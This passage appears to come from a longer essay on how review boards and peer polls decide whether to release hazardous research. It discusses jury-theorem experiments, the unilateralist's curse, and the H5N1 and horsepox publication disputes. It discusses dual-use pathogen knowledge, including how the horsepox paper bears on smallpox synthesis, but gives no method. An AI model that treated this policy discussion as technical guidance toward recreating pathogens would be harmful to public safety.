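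Overall, discussion raised the groups' accuracy from 53% to 60%. It doubled their accuracy on hard statements but reduced it on easy ones, even though individuals' votes became slightly more accurate on both.

The jury theorem explains most of this. If five people vote independently and each is right 77% of the time, the majority is right 92% of the time, exactly as in the silent groups. Discussion raised individual accuracy to 81%, which would have made the majority right 95% of the time if the votes had still been independent. But they weren't, and a group was right only about as often as one of its members. Between 65% and 70% of decisions were unanimous after discussion, compared with 15% to 20% without it.

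Losing that independence helped on hard statements. When most people are wrong, a majority vote magnifies the mistake, which is why silent groups did worse than their individual members. Someone planning a peer poll can't easily tell whether independence will help or hurt, because that depends on whether most experts are right about the hazard.

Results varied greatly between statements. Every group that discussed whether the first modern Olympics took place in Rome got it right (they were in Athens), while every group that discussed whether 90% of Americans wanted stronger background checks on gun sales got it wrong. The quality of discussion varied too. In one group, which discussed the false statement that the number of unauthorized immigrants had risen since 2007, four people each said only that they had answered "true".

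A board can keep some of both benefits by collecting opinions before the discussion starts. Greene and colleagues recommend that board members first think privately and then each share their initial views in full, so that the group doesn't fix on the first idea or defer to its most confident member. If the board also writes these views down, it can see afterwards whether discussion turned a divided group into a unanimous one, which makes the final vote easier to interpret.

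Discussion also helps groups that need unanimous agreement. In 2011, Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv ran an experiment with an abstract task involving balls and urns. In tasks of this kind, each player typically sees a ball drawn from a hidden urn, and the group must guess which urn it came from. *Expert Information and Majority Decisions* (Kawamura and Vlaseros, 2017) reports that deliberation made people in Goeree and Yariv's experiment vote more similarly under different voting rules. This suggests that talking can counteract some of the strategic voting that makes unanimity unreliable in theory. Burdea and Woon report that majority rule in the same experiment was at least as efficient as unanimity, whether or not people could talk.

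### When everyone hears the same expert

Board members can stop judging independently, even without any discussion, if they all receive the same advice. Kawamura and Vlaseros studied this at the University of Edinburgh, where committees of seven or fifteen participants guessed which of two boxes held a prize. Each member received a private hint that was right 65% of the time. In some sessions the whole committee also saw a public hint, representing an expert's opinion, that was right 70% of the time. The committee decided by majority vote, and every member benefited from a correct decision.

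The expert's public hint was more accurate than any one private hint but less accurate than all of them together. If everyone followed their private hint, a committee of seven would be right 80% of the time and a committee of fifteen 89%. Members should therefore have followed their own hint at least 94% of the time when it conflicted with the expert's. They did so only 35% of the time in committees of seven and 31% in committees of fifteen. Every decision by the larger committees matched the expert's hint.

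This made the larger committees worse. They were right 83% of the time without the expert and 70% with the expert, which was the expert's own accuracy. The expert made no statistically significant difference to committees of seven, partly because those without one also made many mistakes. Members still deferred too much after playing sixty rounds with feedback.

Kawamura and Vlaseros varied the public hint to find out why members followed it. When it was right only 60% of the time, members followed their own conflicting hint 82% of the time, so they were not just copying any public hint. When a public hint that was right 70% of the time appeared only in the initial instructions, and not on the screen each round, members followed their own hint 60% of the time. Making the public hint less prominent therefore helped, although the committee still usually reached the answer it favored.

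Many participants also didn't understand how much a group gains from combining its members' information. At the end of some sessions, participants chose whether a computer should follow the public hint or the majority of fifteen private hints. Among those who had played with the 70% expert, only 40% correctly chose the majority. People who understood this often expected others not to, and one person voting independently can't change the result if the other fourteen follow the public hint.

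Under the paper's formula, a committee of seven with 65% accurate members should defer entirely to an expert who is right more than about 92% of the time. For a committee of fifteen, the threshold is 99%. A virologist who has worked with a pathogen for decades may well meet the lower threshold on a laboratory question, such as whether a mutation is stable, but it seems unlikely that anyone does on whether publishing the mutation would do more harm than good.

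The practical lesson for a peer poll is to collect separate opinions before circulating a prominent expert's view. The exact percentages don't carry over to hazardous research. The box game has a right answer, its hints are independent by design, and every player knows how reliable they are. Reviewers of a pathogen study don't know how independent or reliable each other's judgments are, and they get little or no feedback. They might defer more than the players did because they doubt their own competence, or less because of professional pride.

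Burdea and Woon's task is closer to real review because participants brought their own knowledge and misconceptions to it. But the participants were students with three minutes to talk and little at stake, while a review board can spend hours reading documents and request more of them. Board members also have reputations to protect. Kawamura and Vlaseros cite an experiment in which people with reputational concerns tended to misreport their private information, so making deliberations more transparent could make them less informative.

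### Many readers or a few referees

In *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, Arvan, Bright and Heesen (2025) argue for seeking more separate opinions on academic papers generally. They argue that public reviews by any interested reader would identify good papers more reliably than the editor and one to three referees a journal usually relies on.

They support this with three mathematical results. The first applies the jury theorem to whether a paper is good. The second replaces yes-or-no votes with scores, whose average becomes less variable as independent reviewers are added. In the third, reviewers may value different features of a paper, such as novelty or sound methods, and may misjudge them. If these biases are independent and average to zero across all possible reviewers, the crowd's overall standard gets closer to the true one as the crowd grows.

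All three results assume that reviewers are competent, share a rough standard of quality and make independent errors. Arvan and colleagues argue that anyone who trusts ordinary peer review already accepts the first two assumptions, since a few referees would otherwise be useless too. This argument is good for journals but weaker for hazards, because reviewers may disagree about what counts as harm and a whole field may underestimate the same danger.

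Small groups of referees are certainly unreliable. Arvan and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers resubmitted twelve published psychology articles to the journals that had printed them. Nine passed the editors' initial screening and nobody recognized them, but the journals then rejected eight of these, many for "serious methodological flaws."

Some evidence on independence comes from studies that asked academics to predict whether published experiments would replicate. Prediction markets, where participants can see what others think, predicted replication at least as well as surveys that collected opinions separately. This seems to conflict with the Edinburgh result, but shared information may do less damage when people have a reason to challenge it. Traders can profit by betting against a mistaken consensus, while a committee member gains nothing by casting a losing vote.

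Slightly enlarging a panel improves its accuracy only modestly. If each reviewer is right 60% of the time and errs independently, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of five 68%. Adding weaker reviewers can make an unweighted average less accurate. Arvan and colleagues show that giving more weight to better reviewers avoids this, but only if somebody knows which reviewers are better. For dual-use hazards, there is no record of reviewers' accuracy from which to calculate the weights.

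A public poll can't inform the decision to release hazardous research, because the public can review a paper only after its release. Even a confidential poll can add potential unilateralists, so the theorems support asking more people only if those people can't release the full result themselves.

One safeguard Arvan and colleagues propose is to publish specialists' average score alongside the average for all reviewers, so that a large gap prompts readers to look more closely. This would work in a confidential poll too, where a laboratory could compare the scores of virologists and outside biosecurity experts. A gap could expose an assumption that everyone in one field shares, though it would not show which group was right.

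### Direct tests of the curse

Most of these experiments study how groups vote, but under the unilateralist's curse one person can act without a vote. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) studied that situation directly in eight experiments, some with elected policymakers. Participants shared a goal but had different information about whether an action would serve it, and any one of them could make the action happen.

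*Unilateralist* (Baldava, 2025), a computer simulation, describes the game from one of the experiments. A reward is in box A or box B with equal probability. Each player gets a private hint and knows how reliable it is, from 51% to 100%. If any player insists on box B, the group must open it. Otherwise, the group opens box A.

If the hints' reliability is spread evenly between 50% and 100%, one player who follows every hint finds the reward 75% of the time, but five players who each insist on B whenever their hint favours it succeed only 62% of the time. The five do worse because they wrongly open B in 76% of the rounds where the reward is in A. If they insist on B only when their hint is at least 82% reliable, they succeed 86% of the time. With a majority vote, they succeed 90% of the time.

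In a group of fifty, each player should insist on B only with a hint that is at least 97% reliable. Baldava's simulation includes players meant to imitate the experiment's participants. On average, these simulated players require about 76% reliability in small groups and only about one percentage point more in a group of fifty. If all fifty players used a threshold of 76%, the group would find the reward 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The 76% is a modeller's approximation for a course project, not a measured result, but it suggests that people don't become nearly cautious enough as the number who can act increases.

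None of these experiments polled scientists about a real decision to release hazardous research. Esvelt's consultation on gene drive was a real case, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show whether asking others led to a better decision. A review board could run a simple test by recording each member's sealed opinion before discussion, then comparing those opinions with the final decision and with what later became known about the hazard.

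## The H5N1 bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Between November 2011 and March 2012, a US review board considered the same hazardous research twice and reached opposite conclusions. The research concerned H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people and hardly ever spreads between them. About 600 people had confirmed infections between 2003 and 2012, and nearly 60% of them died. Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for humans. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both teams.

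Until then, nobody knew whether H5N1 could acquire this ability. The results were a warning that it might do so naturally. The details might help health officials recognize a dangerous strain in time, but they might also help somebody make one.

### A warning without the details

Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and the two teams submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review them. The board is an independent panel of scientists, lawyers, and public health and security experts. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, the first copies arrived on 12 October with instructions to destroy them after reading. The members exchanged hundreds of emails and spent more than 24 hours on conference calls. On 21 November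 they recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. The board had never recommended restricting a paper before.

Paul Keim, a microbiologist and the board's acting chair, later described the votes to a US Senate committee in *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim* (2012). The members unanimously opposed full publication but split on whether to recommend publishing a version without the key details. He didn't give the vote count or say what the minority wanted, though presumably they wanted nothing published.

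The recommendation was a form of staged disclosure by recipient. The board members thought the basic result carried most of the benefit, because it would alert the world to the threat, while the methods carried most of the risk. They explained this in a statement of 31 January 2012, included in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). The US health department had accepted the advice on 20 December 2011 and passed it on to the authors and journals, who were free to ignore it. They agreed to comply, although both lead researchers criticized the advice.

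On 20 January, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments to make dangerous bird flu viruses spread more easily between mammals, and on experiments with H5N1 viruses that could already spread this way. The pause lasted about a year. The board had discussed a pause in communicating such results, comparing it to the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA. The researchers instead paused the experiments, and the journals separately delayed the papers.

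The World Health Organization (WHO) then invited 22 people to a closed meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February. They included Fouchier and Kawaoka, other flu experts, the journals' editors, and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. The group agreed that publishing these papers without the details was not workable. It preferred full publication after a delay, during which officials would explain the research to the public and review its safety. Keim and Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute that had funded the work, were the two participants who did not support full publication, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012).

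The US board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of both papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that all 18 voting members present recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and that they voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. The board had 22 voting members the previous autumn, so some were probably absent, but four more votes against Fouchier's paper would still have left a majority of 12 to 10. The US government accepted both recommendations on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

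### What changed the board's mind

The official explanation was that better information had become available. The majority concluded that the revised papers did not appear to enable misuse in the near term, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also cited new evidence from wild viruses that made the mutations look more useful for surveillance. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's altered virus appeared to be as dangerous as the natural strain it came from, so the split was about a central fact and not only about how much risk to accept.

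Fouchier's account had changed by then. In November he had called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make." At a public meeting on 29 February he said that it spread less well than seasonal flu and did not severely sicken ferrets that caught it through the air. *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1* (Cohen, 2012) reports that Fauci thought the change came overwhelmingly from clarifying old data, not adding new data. *Science* contacted seven board members after the meeting, and all seven said their first reaction was to keep their existing views. Only six members voted against Fouchier's paper a month later, so at least one of the seven either supported publication or didn't vote.

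A member who switched to supporting full publication need not have become less worried about the virus, because the options had also changed. In November the board could recommend full publication, publication without the details, or no publication. Maher reports in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* that officials had effectively removed the second option by March. Someone who most wanted restricted access, but preferred full publication to none, would have voted against full publication in November and for it in March. At least some members probably switched for this reason, since Keim and several others said afterwards that they would still have preferred restricted access.

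### Why restricted access failed

The plan for restricted access required someone to decide who could see the details, deliver them securely to laboratories around the world, and stop the recipients from passing them on. The WHO group thought these problems could not be solved in the time available. It also doubted that removing the details would achieve much, because the teams had used familiar techniques and knowledgeable scientists could work out the missing details.

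The law made the plan even harder to carry out. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that a 1985 US policy allowed the results of basic research only to be published openly or classified, unless the government invoked export controls. Classifying the papers was impractical because the researchers had done the work in unclassified laboratories. Francis Collins, the NIH director, told the board in March that other countries' export-control and freedom-of-information laws would also prevent a quick solution.

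Restricting access to the papers also created a diplomatic problem. In 2011, after years of negotiation, WHO members had agreed on a system for sharing flu viruses and the benefits of research on them. Countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, could see the restrictions as the United States withholding health information from the people most at risk. Losing their cooperation might make it harder to detect a natural pandemic.

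The board still urged the government to develop a restricted-access system for future papers. It expected researchers to soon produce findings too dangerous to publish widely but useful to some health officials. A more recent proposal, *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, still recommends tiered access to high-risk data and criteria for removing details. A board can usefully recommend staged disclosure only if a system for it already exists, and in this case the government began looking for one after the board made its recommendation.

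### The briefings and the complaint

The board also heard a classified briefing from US intelligence officials in March. Keim said it gave many members the impression that full publication would not appreciably increase the risk of misuse, while withholding the papers would probably have undesirable political consequences. He said the briefing greatly affected members' decisions, according to the hearing record, *Biological Security* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2012). But most members were academic scientists who had to trust the briefing without seeing the supporting evidence, which was classified at a higher level than the meeting.

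The board was in much the same position as the committees in the Edinburgh box experiment, except that it had no figure for how often the expert was right. A mistake in the briefing could have swayed all the members' votes the same way.

Fouchier's paper received six fewer votes than Kawaoka's, although the board heard the same security briefing and lost the same middle option for both. The difference must therefore have come mainly from the papers themselves. Keim said the board considered Kawaoka's approach safer because he had worked with a less virulent virus. Differences between the papers don't explain why support for both rose from zero to at least two-thirds. The clarifications, the briefing, the missing option or all three could have caused that rise.

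Michael Osterholm, a public health researcher at the University of Minnesota, voted for Kawaoka's paper and against Fouchier's. He then complained to the NIH, in a letter dated 12 April that soon leaked, that the agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", but said he was not alleging a sinister motive. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) gives the details, though Osterholm's research centre publishes that outlet.

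His specific objections were that:

- The experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves and had an interest in the decision.
- Nobody working on the front line of H5N1 control was there to test the claim that the papers would help surveillance.
- The security briefing was "useless" and ignored the risk that irresponsible scientists would repeat the experiments in unsafe laboratories.

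Amy Patterson, the NIH official Osterholm had written to, rejected the charge on 25 April. According to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), she said that the only aim had been a rigorous discussion, and that Osterholm had not commented when her staff circulated a draft agenda on 21 March. She said that officials from the WHO and the US Department of Agriculture had represented surveillance and control, and that many members had found the briefing thorough and helpful. Osterholm said he had tried to get other senior flu experts invited, but Patterson said the NIH had received no suggestions from him.

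Keim conceded more to Osterholm. He told the Senate committee that the witness list was biased, since the main speakers were Fouchier, Kawaoka and a scientist who collaborated with both. But he didn't think this had done much damage, because scientists routinely challenge each other's claims and the board had questioned Fouchier for more than two hours.

That answer is fair for the ferret data. It is less convincing for the briefing, because members couldn't examine the evidence behind it, and for the benefits to surveillance, because questioning an enthusiast doesn't replace hearing from someone who does surveillance. Members also had only two hours to read the revised papers, and David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who voted against Fouchier's, said he could not properly assess some of the new data.

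The board's independence was also open to question. The NIH had funded the experiments, managed the board, and funded some members' research. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who supported publishing both papers, admitted that the danger of offending his funder had crossed his mind, but said he had voted according to his conscience. Fauci called the idea of retaliation "preposterous." But people who depend on the same funder can make correlated errors even if the funder never threatens anyone.

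### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier also needed permission from his own government. Many Dutch officials wanted to block the paper but had no law designed for this, so they turned to export controls meant to prevent the spread of weapons. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) explains that the European Union's export rules cover applied life science research but exempt fundamental research. Fouchier said his work was fundamental, though at other times he had said it was meant to prevent bird flu or find vaccines.

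CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* quotes Fouchier saying that he would "never apply for an export permit" for a scientific manuscript. But publishing without one could have meant up to six years in prison, and he eventually applied. The Dutch government granted the licence on 27 April, a week after the US government had approved publication.

The Erasmus Medical Center then went to court to challenge the licence requirement. A district court sided with the government in September 2013, but an appeal court annulled that ruling in July 2015. The appeal court held that Erasmus had no case because it had already received the licence it asked for, so it left open whether the government could demand one. Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had worked on biosecurity for the Dutch academy of sciences, said the common opinion was that researchers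 still had to apply.

The requirement is also hard to apply consistently. Van der Bruggen said publishing in a Dutch journal might not formally count as an export, even though the paper would reach the rest of the world within minutes or days. Conference talks and emails raise the same problem, and Fouchier had presented his first results in Malta without a licence. The academy had recommended a permanent commission to advise scientists, but in October 2014 the government decided its existing offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen objected that these offices were not independent.

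### How well the procedure worked

Only a few people could have released these results, so the unilateralist's curse was weaker than it would be for a discovery known to many laboratories. But a single optimistic author could still have released them, because US law did not prevent the researchers from posting the papers online. The authors and journals followed the board's advice voluntarily. In the Netherlands, Fouchier applied for permission only under threat of prison.

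No procedure controlled the first disclosure. Before the board had seen his paper, Fouchier told the Malta conference that the virus could spread between mammals. If the main danger had been other laboratories learning that this was possible, the review would have started too late to prevent it. The board's plan to keep the details secret made sense only if most of the danger was in those details, and the WHO group doubted that secrecy would work.

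The review could have begun years earlier. In 2006 an NIH panel recommended research into how bird flu might become transmissible between people. Robert Webster, a virologist on the panel, recalled that it paid close attention to laboratory safety but that dual-use concerns "didn't really surface." In 2007 the NSABB recommended a system for identifying such concerns from the start of a project, but the recommendation was largely ignored because scientists resisted new procedures.

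General awareness of the problem was not enough. Fouchier had sat on the advisory board for a Dutch biosecurity code of conduct adopted in 2007, and he believed his project complied with it. Van der Bruggen defended him and argued that such a code makes people think about the issues but does not settle whether a particular experiment is acceptable.

On 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting, the US government issued a policy requiring its agencies to screen for these risks in the research they fund. Keim welcomed earlier reviews but noted that the policy did not require disinterested reviewers. Later US funding rules revised the system.

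The disagreement between the WHO group and the US board shows how much the choice of judges can matter. The WHO group consisted mainly of flu researchers and included both lead authors, whereas the US board had a wider mix of professions. The WHO had also asked its participants to find practical solutions and leave aside the broader debate, while the board had to weigh the risks and benefits of publication.

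Counting the WHO group's view and the board's reversal in March as two independent approvals would overstate the evidence. Keim attended both meetings, the WHO group had already rejected the board's preferred option, and the authors presented their case to both bodies. The board's 18 votes were not independent of each other either, since the members read the same papers and heard the same briefings. Nobody measured the correlation between the members' errors, but if it was 0.5, the board was only as informative as about 1.9 independent judges.

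The voting rule also mattered, because Fouchier's paper received 12 of 18 votes, exactly two-thirds. A default-to-abstain norm requiring four-fifths, or 15 votes, would have stopped it but still allowed Kawaoka's. Whether that would have been better depends on whether the six dissenters were right about the virus.

The procedure delayed Kawaoka's paper by only about seven weeks and Fouchier's by about three months, based on the *Science* editor's statement that both had originally been on track for publication in mid-March. The pause in research lasted longer, and it also stopped experiments in laboratories that had not worked on either paper.

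### After publication

Publication has become the usual outcome of such reviews. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists disputes over the reconstructed 1918 flu virus, two bird flu viruses and horsepox, and in each case the reviewers ultimately favoured publishing. This could mean all the papers were safe enough, or that reviewers find it very hard to refuse finished work.

The clearest evidence about harm from the papers comes from the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences*, which found in 2017 that there had been no public reports of serious biosecurity incidents in the United States since the anthrax letters of 2001. This is reassuring, but it covers only one country and the first five years after the papers appeared.

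Five years without an incident are also weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe. If publication created a 1% chance each year of somebody causing a pandemic, there would still be a 95% chance of five years passing without one. But if such a pandemic would kill a million people, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year. Nobody knows the real probability, and a few years without such a pandemic are too few to distinguish 1% from zero.

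Besides deliberate misuse, the board had worried in 2011 that publishing the details would encourage more laboratories to work on the viruses and make an accidental escape more likely, according to Butler and Ledford in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. Two of its members, Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), wrote in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* that the wider debate had since largely moved from misuse to laboratory safety.

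The benefits are disputed too. Supporters expected the papers to help health officials spot dangerous strains and prepare vaccines. Thomas Inglesby, who directed a biosecurity centre at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, told the Senate committee that surveillance teams analysed very few genetic sequences in real time. Even if they found the mutations in a flock, they would cull it, as they already did with infected birds. He also thought H5N1 vaccines could be made without this research. Fauci replied that basic research often produces benefits only after years of small advances. Both could be right, since Inglesby was mainly talking about the short term.

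To show that publication prevented harm, someone would need to identify an outbreak that officials caught sooner, or a better vaccine that they chose, because of these papers. They would also need to show that the same knowledge would not have emerged without them. Two teams had reached similar results at about the same time using familiar techniques, so others might soon have followed. If so, publishing the details did less harm than the dissenters feared and less good than the majority hoped.

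## The horsepox synthesis of 2016 to 2018

A government advisory board reviewed the H5N1 papers, but the next major dispute over pathogen research involved work that had no comparable review. The dispute began when David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta in Canada, led a team that recreated horsepox, a virus that scientists believe no longer exists in nature. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a company in New York, paid for the work, and the journal *PLOS ONE* published it on 19 January 2018.

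### Why a harmless virus caused alarm

Horsepox doesn't make people ill, but it is related to smallpox, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before its eradication. In *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, Inglesby (2018) explains why the synthesis worried experts. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold live smallpox virus, and researchers need permission from a WHO committee to work with it. No other pathogen has such strict international controls, but anyone who could build the virus would bypass them. Hardly anyone is now immune, so an outbreak could become a global catastrophe.

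The danger therefore came from the information, not the virus that Evans made. He told the WHO committee that his work "was a stark demonstration that this could also be done with variola virus", the virus that causes smallpox. The dispute was about how much the published paper would help someone make variola, and whether its benefits justified that risk.

### Who knew, and when

The fullest account is NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018). Seth Lederman, the head of Tonix, wanted to develop a safer smallpox vaccine from horsepox because he thought the original vaccine had come from a disease of horses. The US Department of Agriculture told him it no longer had its natural sample of horsepox.

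The sample had moved to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where Evans traced it in 2014. The CDC told him how to start the process of getting it, then heard nothing more from him until March 2016, when he asked for the sample to compare with a virus he was already working on. Evans told NPR he had worried that a forgotten restriction on the sample might later stop Tonix from selling a vaccine. Yet his published paper described the only known specimen as "unavailable for investigation."

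Lederman said he learned about the CDC's sample only in February 2017, and that he would not have wanted to synthesize the virus if he had known. Evans thought they had discussed the sample. If Lederman is right, one earlier conversation about it could have prevented the experiment. But he said this after the controversy had begun, and by then he also saw commercial advantages in the synthetic version.

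Accounts also differ on what the WHO knew. Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, say they informed the WHO of their research interests. In 2015 Evans served on a WHO working group on smallpox and DNA technology, and he disclosed on his conflict-of-interest form a possible contract with a company interested in synthesizing a pox virus. But the WHO committee that oversees smallpox research, which also included Evans, heard about the work only in November 2016, when he gave an unscheduled presentation on the finished virus. Both accounts can be true, but disclosing a possible contract did not amount to asking the WHO for advice. Drew Endy, a Stanford synthetic biologist attending his first meeting of the committee, called the synthesis "a unilateral act."

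| Body | When | What it considered | Could it stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC | 2014 and 2016 | Access to its natural sample | No |
| University of Alberta | Before the experiment | Laboratory safety | Yes, but it approved |
| WHO smallpox committee | November 2016 | A finished result | No |
| Four Canadian federal agencies | Before publication | The manuscript, at the authors' request | Not reported |
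| Two leading journals | Before *PLOS ONE* | Whether to publish | Only in their own pages |
| PLOS dual-use committee | Before January 2018 | Whether benefits outweighed risks | Only in PLOS journals |

### How the paper found a publisher

Lederman wanted the work published because Tonix could not otherwise discuss it with investors and partners. He added that a patent application would make it public anyway, so it might not have stayed secret even if every journal had refused it.

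Evans told NPR that his university's lawyers had checked whether publication would break any laws and had consulted Canada's foreign affairs and public health agencies. Noyce and Evans write that comments from the four federal agencies guided the final version, but they don't report the comments.

*How do we control dangerous biological research?* (Lentzos, 2018) reports that two leading science journals rejected the paper, but doesn't name them. According to NPR, at least one noted that the paper would raise biosecurity concerns. *PLOS ONE* then sent the paper to its publisher's committee on dual-use research.

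Grant McFadden, a poxvirus expert at Arizona State University, chaired the committee. He also sat on the WHO smallpox committee and knew Evans well. "Everyone in the pox virus community pretty much knows everyone else," he told NPR. He and about six other members discussed the paper by email for a couple of weeks. They did not consult outside security experts, because they thought they had enough expertise themselves.

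They unanimously supported publication. Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) reproduces the publisher's statement of their reasons. They thought that the horsepox paper contained nothing new that would specifically help anyone make smallpox, and that its benefits, especially for vaccine development, outweighed the risks.

Inglesby and David Relman, the microbiologist who had voted against Fouchier's H5N1 paper, were among the outsiders who tried to stop or delay publication. Ron Atlas, a member of the PLOS committee, said he saw the letters of protest only a few days before the paper came out, though he didn't think they would have changed his mind.

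### Was this the unilateralist's curse?

In *Horsepox synthesis* (2018), the biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis argued that the synthesis might have been a unilateralist error. He imagines 100 scientists who each decide, impartially and in good faith, whether synthesizing horsepox would be good for humankind. The virus will be made if even one of them decides in favour. If each scientist has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, and they decide independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one will do so.

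With ten scientists the chance would be under 10%, so the argument depends on how many people could have done the work. Evans thought many could, and says in CIDRAP's *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy* that other scientists "don't need blueprints." According to the WHO committee's summary, quoted in Defense One's *It’s Getting Too Easy to Create Dangerous Viruses* (2017), the work required no exceptional skills. But Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Case Study*, point out that Evans's laboratory had spent years developing its methods, and think that only well-resourced groups with poxvirus experience could repeat the work.

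Evans's defence strengthens Lewis's diagnosis. If many laboratories could have made horsepox, there were many potential unilateralists, and restraint by most of them would have achieved nothing. Evans's own decision would also have mattered less, because somebody else would probably have made the virus eventually. If few laboratories could have made it, the unilateralist's curse was weaker, but the paper probably taught its readers more.

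The case fits Lewis's model imperfectly. The scientists in the model are impartial, whereas Tonix hoped to earn a government voucher for faster drug review, which it could sell, potentially for hundreds of millions of dollars. Evans said he would not profit personally from a vaccine, though he worked as a consultant for Tonix. There is also no record of other laboratories considering the experiment and deciding against it. Some may have, but others may have lacked a sponsor or an interest in horsepox. Evans may have been the only person to face the decision, rather than the most optimistic of a hundred.

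The unilateralist's curse is easier to see in the search for a publisher. Three journals considered the same paper, and one journal's acceptance was enough for it to be published.

### Was the step foreseeable, difficult and useful?

DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall argued in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus* that such experiments would remain technically challenging even after publication, which would limit misuse. When the horsepox paper appeared, DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018) developed this argument in *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*. They wrote that since 2010, when researchers synthesized a much larger bacterial genome, scientists had not doubted that they could make any virus. They added that the horsepox paper was not a recipe for smallpox, because the viruses differ and a method that worked for horsepox might not work for smallpox.

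DiEuliis and Gronvall concede that an experienced virologist could probably recreate smallpox through trial and error, and that the paper offers general guidance for doing so. They treat the need for experience as a barrier, but a government weapons programme could hire experienced virologists, so their reassurance applies mainly to amateurs.

They also argue that vaccine stockpiles would deter an attack, since the United States has enough doses for most of its population. Inglesby is more pessimistic about these stockpiles because the world's reserves are limited and a few countries hold most of them. Much of this disagreement comes from whether one is assessing the danger to Americans or to everyone.

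If everyone already knew that the synthesis was possible, demonstrating it added little risk but also little knowledge, which weakens foreseeability as a defence. Evans had told the WHO that he did the work to show that it could be done. Inglesby rejects this as a reason for any experiment of this kind, because it would justify creating a new pandemic risk to prove that the risk exists.

The remaining justification was the vaccine. Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar at George Mason University, examined it in detail. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, finds that it rested on four assumptions, all of which had to be true:

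- The modern smallpox vaccine descends directly from horsepox. Koblentz replies that the strain Evans recreated came from a Mongolian outbreak in 1976 and is probably a cousin of the vaccine virus, not its ancestor.
- Horsepox would be a safer vaccine. He finds no clear sign of this in its genes.
- Existing vaccines are not safe enough. Older ones had caused heart inflammation in some people, but the United States, Japan and Canada were already stockpiling newer ones that did not.
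- Somebody would pay for a new one. Development could cost $750 million or more, and the US government, the only large buyer, had said that it preferred to improve the vaccines it had.

Even if each assumption independently had a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 24%. DiEuliis and Gronvall respond that stockpiled vaccines expire and that governments may replace them with something new. They also list possible benefits that don't depend on a smallpox vaccine, such as treatments for cancer and protection against monkeypox. Koblentz accepts that the research might help with cancer, but Tonix had used the smallpox vaccine to justify the research, and the PLOS committee also gave particular weight to vaccines.

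Koblentz makes the stronger argument about the smallpox vaccine. Evans himself told NPR that he could argue either side of whether horsepox would be useful, "depending on the day of the week." It is harder to say whether publication was a wrongful release, because weak benefits make it a mistake only if the paper also added an appreciable risk, and specialists still disagreed about whether it did.

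### What the reviewers were asked

The University of Alberta's biosafety officers approved the experiment, but their job was to protect laboratory workers and the surrounding community from accidents, and horsepox posed little danger of that kind. As Inglesby argues, the main risk was global and came from the information, and a competent biosafety review could miss it. Lewis and colleagues see the same weakness throughout biology, where security procedures handle dangerous materials better than dangerous knowledge.

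Evans told the WHO that the authorities "may not have fully appreciated the significance" of the steps involved or the potential need to regulate them. Scientific American's *Scientists Re-created an Extinct Virus* reports that he was also vice dean of research at the university that approved his work. The only body with clear power to stop the experiment was therefore reviewing one of its own senior officials, though that doesn't mean that anyone favoured him.

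The PLOS committee did consider the information, though it defined the risk narrowly. Volker Thiel, a virologist who was the paper's academic editor, defends the committee's conclusion. He argues in *Synthetic viruses* (2018) that other scientists had already reported each of the steps. Koblentz disagrees, saying that the team had to overcome several new obstacles. But even if Thiel is right, a complete account that is known to work can save a reader much of the effort of finding the pieces, choosing between them and discovering which fail. For this reason, Inglesby thought it unwise to put all the details in one paper.

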